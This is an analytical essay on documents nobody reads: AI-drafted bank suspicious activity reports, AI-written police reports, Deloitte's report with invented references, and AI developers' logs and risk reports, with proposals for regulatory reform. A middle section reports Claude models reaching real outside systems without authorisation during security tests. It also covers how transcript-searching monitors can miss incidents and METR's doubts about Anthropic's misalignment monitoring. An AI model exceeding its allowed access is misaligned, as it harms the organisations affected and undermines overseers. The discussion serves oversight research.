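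The photocopier result is shaky too. Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, points out that each small-favour group had only 15 or 16 people. For small favours, the empty reason raised agreement by 33 percentage points with a standard error of 14, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 61 points. Over small and big favours together, the gain was 12.5 points with a standard error of 11, which is compatible with no effect.

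Folkes, in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985), ran three more studies at photocopiers. In one, fewer people agreed when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening to the reason. The other two, with 42 and 96 people, reused requests from the original experiment and didn't replicate its results. These studies were small as well. Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not". That fairly summarizes their own table, but it is a much weaker claim than the one in popular books. Gelman looked for an exact replication and didn't find one.

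The Colorado Division of Probation Services' *Decisions Made on Autopilot?* (2018) uses the photocopier experiment to advise probation supervisors to look out for officers acting on autopilot. The advice may be good, but the experiment is poor evidence for it. Its participants were giving up a little of their own time to a stranger, whereas officials are trained, make decisions about other people, and may have to defend those decisions. But officials also see the same kind of document hundreds of times, and Langer and colleagues expect scripts to form under such repetition.

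If the pattern did carry over, reasons would matter least where accepting them takes no effort. An examiner can accept a closure rationale and move on to the next file, but has to write up a finding to reject it. An FIU analyst can leave a report in the database without doing anything. Opening an investigation takes weeks of work, so an investigator would be more like the person asked for a big favour, and would want to know what was wrong with the wire transfers.

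Researchers could test this directly by giving examiners sets of closure files that contain no reason, a real reason or an empty one, such as "we closed the alert because the activity did not require a report". Nobody seems to have done so. Using language models would make the experiment more realistic, because they can expand that empty sentence into a fluent page.

### Signs of ritual in AI-written narratives

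These theories suggest four things to look for. None of them is proof, and each has an innocent explanation.

Boilerplate is text that would fit any customer, so it can't help anyone decide about a particular one. Filers used plenty of it before AI. Drafting tools could add more, and could also hide it from software that measures text similarity, because a language model can word the same reason in many ways. A better test is to remove the names, dates and amounts from twenty narratives and ask an analyst to match them with their case files. If the analyst does no better than chance, the reasoning was boilerplate. A standard layout doesn't count against a narrative, because it helps readers find things. There don't seem to be any published figures comparing the amount of boilerplate in human and AI-written SARs.

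Scoring reports on completeness is an example of what Meyer and Rowan described as replacing goals with categories. The evaluations of drafting tools show this fairly clearly, since no outside investigator judged the drafts. Completeness has some value, so the sign of ritual is a completeness score that rises while the reports become no more useful. Detecting this would require completeness scores and investigators' ratings for the same reports, and no such comparison seems to be public.

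One sign that a document has become a ritual is that the organisation writing it never hears whether it helped. The organisation can then only learn to satisfy the people it does hear from. Co-Investigator AI learns from corrections by the bank's own investigators. If they mostly correct what examiners would criticise, the drafts will get better at satisfying examiners. Banks in the United States lack feedback, partly for reasons of confidentiality. This is less of a problem in Britain, where the UKFIU publishes examples of useful reports. It is unclear whether any bank has used feedback from an FIU to change its drafting software.

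The most important sign that a document has become a ritual is that it doesn't change anyone's decisions, because that is what makes it a ritual. The evidence is mixed. OCBC's analysts reported that the AI-written explanations drew their attention to red flags they might have missed, and the British authorities stop some payments because of what a bank wrote. But neither case shows how often the wording of an AI draft changes what someone does. A bank could find out by giving analysts the same alerts with the generated text, without it, or with text that gives a different plausible reason.

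Writing out the reasons for closing a case can be worthwhile even if it rarely changes the decision. If each rationale takes 20 minutes and leads the analyst to reverse one decision in 50, each reversal takes about 17 hours of work. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the reversed cases are. Software that writes the rationale in seconds would save almost all of that time, but the reversals may also disappear, because they came from the analyst's own effort to explain the decision.

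### What unread records can still do

Defenders of paperwork can reply that this approach puts too much weight on readers, since records may deter misconduct just because somebody could read them. Suppose an analyst can save 30 minutes by not opening the shop owner's loan file. If there is a 1% chance that an examiner will read the narrative and notice, and the penalty would be equivalent to 100 hours of work, the expected penalty is one hour. The analyst is therefore better off opening the file.

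But this argument depends on the examiner noticing the problem. If a polished draft means that examiners who read it spot the problem only one time in ten, the expected loss falls to six minutes and skipping the file becomes worthwhile. A fluent draft can therefore weaken deterrence even if examiners read just as many files.

Records can also support later cases against the bank or its staff. If a bank employee turns out to have taken bribes from a customer, prosecutors will want to know who closed the customer's alerts and what reasons they gave. A closure rationale that nobody opened for four years can become important because its author wrote it before knowing what would come out. If AI drafted the rationale, it still shows who approved the closure, but it is weaker evidence of what the employee believed, since the employee can say that the software wrote it and they only clicked.

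A new analyst who reads thirty old narratives about structuring will also learn what the bank looks for and how to describe it. Drafting tools can pick up the same things when they receive earlier narratives as examples, so an unread report can influence many later ones, including through its mistakes. The false claim that the shop owner's wires had no connection with the business could serve as a model for the next small importer's report.

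The most ambitious defence is that commitments made for show can become real. Meyer and Rowan think that people who publicly support an organisation's formal commitments also commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes. A compliance officer hired by a bank mainly to please the regulator has a professional interest in taking the job seriously, and may start asking awkward questions. In *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) examined strategic planning in a random sample of 200 American nonprofits. They found that some adopted plans only symbolically or carried them out only symbolically, while in others planning became routine.

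This often doesn't happen, as with the Canadian employees who never looked at their ethics code. *Working Law*, Edelman's 2016 book, likewise argues that many civil rights policies did little to change discrimination. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a discussion of the book, leaves to future research the question of what conditions might make symbolic structures effective.

In Meyer and Rowan's account, at least, the change happens because staff feel bound by what they have signed up to, and so fix problems that the formal rules ignore. An analyst who writes and signs a narrative has committed to it in a way that could plausibly affect how they treat the next case. It is less clear that an analyst who approves hundreds of AI drafts a day makes any such commitment.

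## AI-written records in policing, consulting and AI development

Some American police officers also sign text that software drafted. Unlike a bank analyst, an officer may later have to defend that text in court against a lawyer looking for flaws in it.

### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

Axon, which sells body cameras to police departments, also sells Draft One, a tool that turns a camera's audio into a written report. Draft One runs on a variant of ChatGPT, according to beSpacific's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, which excerpts an Ars Technica article. The officer is supposed to correct the draft, check it for bias and add context.

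The tool works from audio, so a draft can't include anything the officer saw but nobody mentioned. A knife on a kitchen table gets into the report only if somebody talks about it or the officer adds it later. The City of Boulder, Colorado, warns that drafts can also be worse when an incident is chaotic, several people talk at once, an interview runs long or the crime is serious. People presumably read reports on serious crimes most closely.

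Boulder says one advantage of a draft is that it can supply details the officer has forgotten. This is also a drawback if the officer has to testify, because someone who has just read a detail may come to believe they remember it.

A supervisor approves the report, a prosecutor uses it to decide on charges, and a defence lawyer can compare it with the footage. The footage makes a police report much easier to check than a SAR. But in July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, found that readers often couldn't tell which parts of a report came from the AI and which from the officer. EFF had reviewed police reports, emails, department policies, software settings and Axon's manuals.

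Draft One doesn't keep the original draft. EFF adds that if an officer generates a report several times, nobody can tell whether the AI interpreted the audio differently each time. Axon points to its audit log, but EFF obtained examples and learned little from them about how officers used the tool.

Suppose an officer files a report saying that a driver refused to get out of the car, but the footage shows that the driver never heard the order. The officer was careless if the AI wrote that sentence, but may have lied if he or she added it. Without the AI's draft, the officer can blame the software and the defence lawyer can't show otherwise. So EFF's worry that the tool makes it easier to lie under oath is plausible, although its investigation doesn't show how often the reports are wrong.

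In 2025, Utah and California passed laws requiring police reports to disclose that AI helped write them and officers to vouch that they reviewed the text. California's Senate Bill 524 also requires departments to keep the first AI draft for as long as the final report, with a record of who used the tool and which footage it worked from. The disclosure alerts a defence lawyer that AI may have written a particular statement in the report, but the lawyer needs the first draft to check.

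Axon's main selling point is that its tool saves time. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* traces an advertised saving of 82% to a testimonial from the police in Fort Collins, Colorado. According to KQED, that department averaged eight minutes per report with the tool and 23 without, a saving of 65%. Ian Adams, a former officer who now teaches at the University of South Carolina, distrusted the 82% figure because it came from officers' own estimates, and he set up a trial with the police in Manchester, New Hampshire.

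The trial, published as *No Man's Hand* (2024), randomly assigned the tool to some of 85 patrol officers, who wrote 755 reports. Officers with the tool were not significantly faster. A comparison over a full year and 6,084 reports gave the same result. Results from one department may not hold for others, and newer versions may do better, but a saving of 65% would probably have shown up in these results. The police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after three months. According to EFF, their deputy chief told reporters that reviewing the drafts had cut into the time saved.

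Studies of the quality of AI-drafted police reports asked people who use such reports to judge them, while the evaluations of SAR drafting tools did not ask people who use SARs. Axon had 24 experts, including district attorneys, read 120 narratives without knowing which ones the AI had drafted. In a later study, 92 senior officers, who averaged 22 years' experience of approving reports, judged 80 reports, 20 of which came from Draft One. The ACLU of Oregon, which is critical of the technology, cites that study as further evidence that the technology's benefits may be illusory. Readers need the footage to judge whether a report is true, though they can judge its clarity and completeness from the report alone.

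### A consultancy report with invented sources

In December 2024, an Australian government department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system that penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations. CFO Dive reports that the contract was worth about A$440,000. The intended readers were the officials who had to decide what to fix, and then the public.

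Emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released under freedom-of-information law show how some of those officials checked the text. On 1 July 2025, three days before the final version was due, a staff member sent Deloitte a list of a dozen formatting problems, including broken links in eleven footnotes. So somebody had clicked through the footnotes, but this check couldn't catch the references that later caused the trouble, because they were to books and articles without links.

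On 22 August, a journalist at the Australian Financial Review asked the department about those references after a tip from a welfare academic. Fortune (2025) says Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, alerted the media. The report attributed two books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that she had not written, and an article to Carolyn Adams that apparently didn't exist. It also got the title of an article by Terry Carney wrong. The journalist thought Carney's argument went against the recommendation it was cited to support, but Deloitte called that objection misguided.

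Deloitte replied the same evening that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later, the journalist raised a quotation that the report attributed to a federal judge. The report had misspelled the judge's name, the quotation did not appear in the court's order, and the order did not contain the paragraphs cited.

In early September, Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which had agreed to AI only for analysing computer code, complained that Deloitte had never told it about these uses. It demanded a refund of the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract. Deloitte sent a corrected version on 26 September, and the department published it online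 a week later. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, counted more than a dozen deletions of nonexistent references and footnotes. In October, Deloitte (2025) apologised and conceded that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

Deloitte maintained throughout that the corrections did not change its findings. That may well be true, since many footnotes refer to interviews and documents it held on file. If so, the false references were ritual in the sense used here, because the report could have cited other works, or none, and reached the same conclusions.

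The corrections suggest the same. Six footnotes had cited different pages, from 45 to 125, of one nonexistent book by Crawford. Deloitte replaced all six with a single chapter that Crawford wrote with two colleagues. It replaced the Adams article, supposedly about lessons from the social security system, with one about the office of the Australian Information Commissioner. Somebody probably went looking for real sources to fit sentences that were already there, though the consultants may have used these works from the start and the software may have garbled the citations.

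After the journalist asked, the department checked each reference and marked it as accurate or in need of review. It still marked as accurate a reference whose web address ended in the department's own domain name, repeated several times with "+2" in between, which looks like text copied from a chatbot's answer. The reference was accurate in that the document existed. Checking all 140 or so footnotes before publication would have taken about three working days, at ten minutes each.

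Officials may still have read the report's findings very carefully and left the footnotes to someone working from a list of links. Rudge knew the field and could check the references against publicly available library catalogues and court records.

### Logs that only software can read

AI agents leave transcripts of their work, which include the commands they ran, the results, and the reasoning they wrote along the way. These transcripts are more direct records than a report written afterwards, but as with OnePay's log, the commands are better evidence than the stated reasoning.

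It is hard to find anyone to read these records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

Anthropic found the first three incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic noticed the gap in August 2026, while gathering files to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. By then the evidence had been in the logs for about seven months. Anthropic might have found the incident anyway, without preparing files for an outside reader.

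It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, about a hundred times the number of SARs filed in the United States in a year. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. People spending ten minutes on each flagged transcript would have needed about 960 working years. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

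This is good evidence that no obvious cases remain, but weaker evidence about unusual ones, because a transcript without the expected signs never reached the second stage. Claude might also accept the same false premise as the model it was reviewing, and mistake a real break-in for a harmless exercise. It recognised the four known incidents, but that is a small test.

### What a skilled reader changed in a risk report

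AI developers also write long justifications for their own decisions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend. It rated the risk as low, up from very low in February. The report has a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment", so an AI system was one of its reviewers, but that isn't evidence that an AI wrote it.

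People did read the 186-page public version, though they could see only what Anthropic had chosen to publish. Most news coverage led with the change in the misalignment rating. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argued that a later section was more serious, because it disclosed that a safeguard had not run on the contractor chats for eleven months. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi reviewed the document topic by topic and highlighted, among other things, unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources.

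METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on the fuller internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

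Anthropic itself argues on all of these grounds. It claims that the models lack strong covert abilities, that serious misalignment is unlikely and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. METR accepted the rating but disagreed about the reasoning, which affects what a reader should expect from the next rating. A conclusion that depends on weak models will no longer hold when the models improve, but one that depends on good safeguards might.

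METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders could not have learned this from the public version, however carefully they read it.

Earlier reviews had also led to revisions, whereas a bank almost never gets this kind of response to a SAR. After METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the first of the series, both sides revised their texts. METR (2026) reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6 dated 11 February and received a revised version by 3 March. In May, METR (2026) judged that another Anthropic report hadn't adequately supported its conclusion, and again expected the public version to change.

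METR's independence had limits. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, though it did neither. That month, Anthropic gave six METR staff roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team and had no veto over their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report (Akinai, 2026). It kept the right to redact confidential information.

Anthropic used that right heavily in November, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The evaluators knew far more than they had in October, but the public could check less of their reasoning. METR could still disclose that evidence had been removed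 and list the kinds missing.

In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares what different readers had seen. The public report stated that AI had made research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, and stated that this was more likely too high than too low but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

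Cotra (2026), who worked on one of METR's investigations, makes a more basic complaint in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that most of what AI companies claim about safety is too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. A SAR is easier to check. The sentence "The wires have no evident connection with furniture repair" is false, but a reader with the loan file can show that.

### Readers with a reason to find fault

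The cases differ in whether anybody gains by finding a mistake, and in what that person can see.

| Record | Who would want to find a mistake | Whether they can read it | What they can check it against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Police report | Defence lawyer | Yes, once there is a case | Footage, but often not the AI's draft |
| Deloitte's report | Any expert in the field | Yes | Published books, articles and court orders |
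| AI agents' logs | Outside evaluators, organisations the agent harmed | Only what the developer shares | Other records of what the agent did |
| Anthropic's risk report | Outside evaluators, critics, competitors | The public version, or the internal one for METR | Private data for METR, very little for others |
| SAR | The customer | No | Their own records, if they knew what to look for |

It is enough for such a reader to gain something by finding an error and lose nothing by reporting it; they don't have to be hostile. Rudge fit that description, but METR fits it less well because it needs Anthropic's permission to see the evidence. Cotra therefore wants evaluators to publish as much evidence as they can, so that outsiders can notice if a company has picked a friendly evaluator.

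Not every record that an opponent could challenge gets a careful reading. Most American criminal cases end in a guilty plea, and no lawyer cross-examines the officer about the report. We know about Deloitte's references only because somebody noticed them, so we can't tell from that case how many similar reports have gone unnoticed. But the officer and the consultant can't know which text an opponent will check, and they face consequences if they are caught. Deloitte had to repay nearly A$100,000 and apologise in public. By contrast, a bank that makes a false statement about a customer in a suspicious activity report is protected from being sued over it.

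Examiners and investigators read SARs critically, but they have little to gain from finding a false sentence about a customer. The shop owner would gain from finding one, but confidentiality rules keep the owner from reading the report.

A prosecution would bring in a defence lawyer, but that would only partly solve the problem. The prosecutor would rely on the bank's records, and the SAR would normally stay confidential. Even if the lawyer produced the import contract and won the case, the sentence about the wires would still be in FinCEN's database for the next agent who searched for the trading company.

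## Ways to make a justification answerable to a reader

The shop owner is not allowed to see the bank's report, so any remedy has to rely on the people who are. Regulators can ask banks to write less, so that each report gets more attention, or tell them what happened to earlier reports. They can also check a few reports thoroughly, or change the format so that checking takes less time.

### Four answers about writing less

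American regulators have started by asking for less. In October 2025, FinCEN and the four federal agencies that supervise banks and credit unions answered four questions about suspicious activity reports (FinCEN, 2025).

| Question | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| Must a bank report cash transactions near $10,000 if nothing else suggests evasion? | No |
| Must it review a customer again after filing a SAR, to see whether the activity continued? | No, it can rely on its ordinary monitoring if that is reasonably designed to catch such activity |
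| When is the next report due if the bank chooses to follow the 90-day cycle? | Day 150, if it detected the activity on day 0 and filed its first report on day 30 |
| Must it document a decision not to file? | No, and a short statement will usually do if it chooses to |

The second answer corrects a practice that no regulator had formally required. In October 2000, FinCEN suggested as a "general rule of thumb" that banks report continuing activity at least every 90 days. Over time, people came to read this as requiring a separate review of every reported customer.

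These answers should free some of the analysts' time. The fourth also makes it easier not to file, which weakens one incentive for defensive filing. But there doesn't seem to be any published evidence yet on whether banks write less or investigate better as a result.

Change will probably be slow. FinCEN stresses that the answers change no legal requirements and create no new supervisory expectations. KPMG's *FinCEN* (2025) noted that the examination manual didn't yet reflect them (it now carries a notice), and advised banks to make changes step by step and discuss them early with internal auditors and supervisors. Leaving the 90-day cycle could also produce more reports for some customers, such as the shop owner who makes deposits every week, because a bank outside the cycle has to meet the ordinary 30-day deadline each time it detects new suspicious activity.

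The main objection to shorter closure rationales is that an analyst sometimes notices a mistake while writing one. Another problem is that permission to write a short note has little effect when AI can write a long one with no effort from the analyst. An upper limit might work better. If regulators asked for at most three sentences on a routine closure, the analyst would have to decide which fact settled the case.

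### The 2026 programme rule

In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed a broader change to the rules on banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. The proposal separates *establishing* a programme (designing its policies, testing, training and management) from *maintaining* it (carrying it out "in all material respects"). A bank with a properly designed programme would face enforcement or other major supervisory action under the rule only for a "significant or systemic" failure to carry it out. Bank regulators acting on FinCEN's authority would have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before a major supervisory action and consider its views.

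If banks believe this, they should have less reason to file a report just to avoid punishment for missing one customer. But much of the pressure on them comes from smaller criticisms. GAO found that regulators cited about 23% of the banks they supervised for Bank Secrecy Act violations each year from fiscal 2015 to 2018, and only a small percentage of the violations involved weaknesses in the compliance programme itself. Examiners could presumably still make these smaller criticisms under the new rule.

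FinCEN also says it doesn't want to permit "paper programs" that meet the requirements on their face but don't help detect crime. In its example, a bank's policies would not count as reasonably designed if the bank's own testing showed that a new type of customer was high-risk but it kept treating those customers as low-risk. This is a good test for ritual documentation because it depends on whether a document changed what the bank did.

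The proposal is less demanding about the reports themselves. In 2020, FinCEN considered defining an effective programme partly by whether it gave the authorities highly useful information. Under the 2026 definition, a programme is effective if the bank has established and maintained it as required, so a bank could meet the definition even if none of its reports ever helped anyone. There is a case for this, since a bank can't control what investigators do with its reports and rarely finds out.

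The rule isn't yet in force. The comment period ended on 9 June. The Federal Reserve hadn't joined the other bank regulators' April proposal, but it issued a matching one in July. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described them all as proposals in late October. According to K2 Integrity (2026), FinCEN's version would take effect 12 months after the final rule, so late 2027 is about the earliest it could start. *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) reports a debate over whether the overhaul will make supervision smarter or just weaker.

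Whether a justification is answerable to a reader depends partly on how examiners tell a systemic failure from an isolated one. One wrong sentence about a furniture shop looks isolated. If the drafting software makes the same mistake about every small importer, the failure is systemic, but an examiner who sees only one file can't know that.

### Higher thresholds

Congress could also reduce the number of reports by raising the dollar amounts that trigger them. According to CU Times (2025), a House bill, H.R. 1799, would raise the threshold for currency transaction reports from $10,000 to $30,000 and the threshold for suspicious activity reports from $5,000 to $10,000. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Senate Republicans introduced a bill in October 2025 to raise both thresholds.

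FinCEN's programme proposal does not change the thresholds. In a letter that June, two Republican chairmen on the House Financial Services Committee (2026) called this deeply disappointing and noted that the committee had advanced H.R. 1799. In July, FinCEN's director told lawmakers that Treasury officials might still act (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties to raise AML*). By September, the Treasury was considering higher thresholds that depend on how long a bank has known the customer (PYMNTS, 2026, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*).

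According to a FinCEN analysis reported by GAO, doubling both the CTR and SAR thresholds would have reduced banks' CTR filings by 65% and SAR filings by 21% in 2018. GAO (2024) estimates that a CTR threshold fully adjusted for inflation would have been about $72,880 in 2023 and would have cut CTRs by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

Most of the reduction would therefore be in forms that have no narrative. If the 21% still held, the United States would receive about 3.8 million SARs a year instead of 4.8 million. Reading them all would take about 400 people instead of 500, and checking them all would take 9,500 instead of 12,000. This would help a little, but most narratives would still go unchecked.

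Law enforcement agencies told GAO that fewer reports would give them less financial intelligence and harm their investigations. The IRS says that in nearly 67% of its criminal investigations in fiscal 2025, the primary subject had a currency transaction report on file, and in nearly 80% the primary subject had a suspicious activity report. CPA Practice Advisor's *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations* reports that cases using these filings had a 98% conviction rate over three years. But most of the agency's investigations have some filing on the main subject, so that rate mostly reflects its overall conviction record. None of these figures shows how many of the useful reports fell below the proposed thresholds.

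The House letter has the same weakness. It says that 4% of SARs lead to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement, a figure from a 2018 report by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks. An agent often has to contact the bank to check a report, so the figure gives some indication of how rarely reports are checked. It doesn't show that reports on small amounts lead to fewer inquiries than reports on large ones.

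The amount of money is also a poor guide to whether a report matters. A $6,000 payment by a confused pensioner could be more urgent than the shop owner's $102,300. A bank could still report the pensioner's payment voluntarily and keep its legal protection, but a busy compliance department may not.

If the threshold for a currency transaction report (CTR) rose to $30,000, banks would have less reason to report $9,000 deposits as structuring, because customers would no longer need to keep deposits that small to avoid a CTR. Customers would adapt too, and someone who wanted to avoid a CTR could deposit $29,000 at a time.

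FinCEN can vary reporting thresholds by area. In September 2026 it renewed an order requiring money services businesses, such as money transmitters, in parts of Texas and New Mexico to file CTRs on cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000, and narrowed the order from whole counties to particular zip codes. According to Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024), GAO wants FinCEN, before it changes the rules, to study which CTRs law enforcement has been less likely to access. FinCEN could do the same for SARs by taking those between $5,000 and $10,000 from a few years ago and counting how many anyone opened or followed up.

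The savings for banks would be limited even if every report were abolished, because reporting accounted for an average of 28% of the direct cost of complying with the Act in GAO's sample of 11 banks.

### Telling filers what happened to their reports

Higher thresholds reduce the number of reports a bank files, but the bank still doesn't learn which of the remaining ones are good. America's Credit Unions (2025), a trade association, complains that narratives take a long time to draft and that law enforcement gives little feedback on their quality or usefulness. Participants at a House hearing in May 2026 also called for more feedback, according to Orrick (2026).

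In 2019, GAO recommended that FinCEN look for ways to give financial institutions regular feedback on their own reports. Congress also wanted institutions to get feedback when it passed the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020. In 2024, GAO recommended that FinCEN set goals and measures for the usefulness of currency transaction reports. In 2025, IRS Criminal Investigation started CI-FIRST, a programme meant to show financial institutions how investigators use their reports.

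Feedback should improve SARs, because people usually write better when they know what the reader needed. But no trial of CI-FIRST or any other scheme seems to have measured whether it does.

FinCEN could run a fairly simple trial to test whether feedback improves reports. It would randomly choose half of a group of banks to receive comments on some of their reports. A year later, investigators who didn't know which banks had received comments would rate new reports from both halves. If feedback raised the share of useful narratives from 20% to 30%, the trial would need about 290 reports from each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice it would need more, because reports from the same bank tend to resemble each other.

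The comments needn't take much time. If investigators spent ten minutes commenting on one SAR in every thousand, the work would take 800 hours a year, or about half of one person's time. A few institutions file a large share of all SARs, so comments to them could affect many reports.

The content of readers' comments matters more than their number. If FinCEN only told banks how often agencies opened their reports, drafting tools could raise that number by mentioning every counterparty. Investigators could instead report whether the narrative added anything to the other fields and whether anything in it was wrong.

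The second question could finally lead the bank to correct the sentence about the wires. The agent who found the import contract would tell the bank, and the bank would file an amended report. The next agent who searched for the trading company would see the correction.

The usual objection to giving banks feedback on their reports is secrecy. A bank that learns of an investigation might close the account or treat the customer differently, and the suspect might notice. This is a good reason to delay some feedback or to combine comments on many reports. It is a weaker reason in the shop owner's case, because once the agent asks for the bank's documents, the bank already knows that somebody is interested.

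A bank can learn less from feedback that arrives late, though. If an agency first opens a report four years after the bank filed it, the bank may already have replaced its drafting software twice.

### Checking a random sample in depth

A regulator can pick reports at random, obtain the bank's evidence and look for mistakes, without waiting for an investigator to need a report.

Suppose a fraction *d* of a bank's reports contain a fault, such as a sentence that the bank's own files would disprove. A randomly chosen report is sound with probability 1 − d. If the checker picks *n* reports independently, the chance that all of them are sound is (1 − d)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one fault, that must be no more than 5%:

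(1 − d)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − d) ≤ ln(0.05). Because ln(1 − d) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − d)

| Share of reports with a fault | Reports to check | Hours, at four per report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 14 | 56 |
| 5% | 59 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,196 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 11,980 |

The required sample size doesn't depend on how many reports a bank files, so 299 are enough whether it files 5,000 a year or 500,000. Checking 299 reports from each of the ten largest filers, which together submit a large share of all SARs, would take about eight people.

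Examiners already sample compliance records, but mostly to test the bank's process. In a more in-depth check, an examiner would also test whether the statements in a record are true, even if the analyst followed every procedure. For example, the examiner might open a loan file to verify a sentence about wire transfers.

The calculation also assumes that the checker recognises every fault. If the checker notices only half of them, they would have to read 598 reports to detect a 1% fault rate. A missing import contract is harder to notice than a wrong total, so the number needed could be even higher.

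A sample can easily miss a fault that is concentrated in one kind of case. If the software gets every small importer wrong, but small importers make up only 0.1% of reports, a sample of 299 reports has a 26% chance of including any of them. A separate sample of small importers would reveal the fault almost at once, but somebody has to think of taking one.

Reading a sample of filed reports won't reveal every fault. To test whether the software's stated reason is its real one, the checker has to change the input and run the software again. The sample also can't show which customers the bank should have reported but didn't, so the checker needs a second sample, of alerts that were closed without a report.

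Finding one fault doesn't show how common such faults are. If exactly one of 299 checked reports is wrong, the bank's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01% to just under 2%. To learn more, the checker would have to look at more reports or find out what caused the mistake. Finding the cause is more useful when AI drafts the reports, because a mistake in the software's instructions probably affects many other reports and the bank can fix it for all of them. The result of the check also goes out of date when the bank changes its software.

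Sampling changes a bank's behaviour only if a finding has consequences. Suppose a bank files 100,000 reports a year and spends $20 per report, or $2 million a year, on checking loan files. If it stops, 1% of its reports will contain a false statement, and a regulator who samples 299 reports will have a 95% chance of catching at least one. The bank will still save money by stopping unless it expects a finding to cost it more than about $2.1 million. If it only has to correct the reports in the sample, it will keep nearly all of the $2 million. Sampling ten times as many reports would barely change this, because the regulator already had a 95% chance of finding a false statement.

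Instead of fining the bank, the regulator could make it recheck all 100,000 reports, which would cost about as much as the bank had saved. FinCEN's proposed programme rule might also help, because a bank that doesn't reasonably address warnings from its own testing would risk serious supervisory action. But the rule also gives banks a reason to test only superficially, so that they find fewer problems they would have to address.

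The main objection is that punishing false statements will make banks write vaguely. The bank might replace its sentence about the wires with "The bank does not know why the customer sends these payments", which would be an improvement because it is true. But if banks removed every specific reason for suspicion, investigators would lose the most useful part of the narrative. A checker should also mark a narrative as faulty if it gives no reason for suspicion, and a regulator should act on patterns of mistakes rather than on every honest error.

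### Linking each sentence to its evidence

Checkers spend much of their time finding the record behind a sentence. A drafting tool can save that time by linking each claim to its source. For example, a sentence about a shop owner's deposits would link to the eleven spreadsheet rows that list them, and a reader could compare the two in a minute.

The sentence about the wires is a claim that a connection does *not* exist, so no transaction can support it. It should link instead to a list of the places where the bank looked for one. A reader who saw that the loan file wasn't on the list would know to ask for that file.

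The evidence for linking is promising but indirect. Lijo's model of review predicts that fewer errors get through when they are easier to find, but nobody seems to have tested linked SARs on FIU analysts or police. Links take very little work to produce, but they are harder to use outside the bank because the bank keeps most of the documents.

Links can become a formality if readers check only that they exist. In the alert-triage system that Torres and colleagues tested, almost every citation pointed to a real item, but the item didn't always contain the names and figures in the sentence that cited it. The officials who checked Deloitte's footnotes for broken links missed the false references.

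The sampling formula also works for links. If 5% of links don't support their sentences, following 59 randomly chosen links gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that doesn't. At a minute per link, this takes about an hour, much less time than checking 59 whole reports, but it won't reveal evidence that the bank left out.

### Replacing prose with fields

Fields are even easier to check than linked sentences, because software can reject an impossible date or a total that doesn't match the transactions. Court (2026), of the Bank Policy Institute, told Congress that simpler and more standardised SAR and CTR forms would free bank investigators from box-checking.

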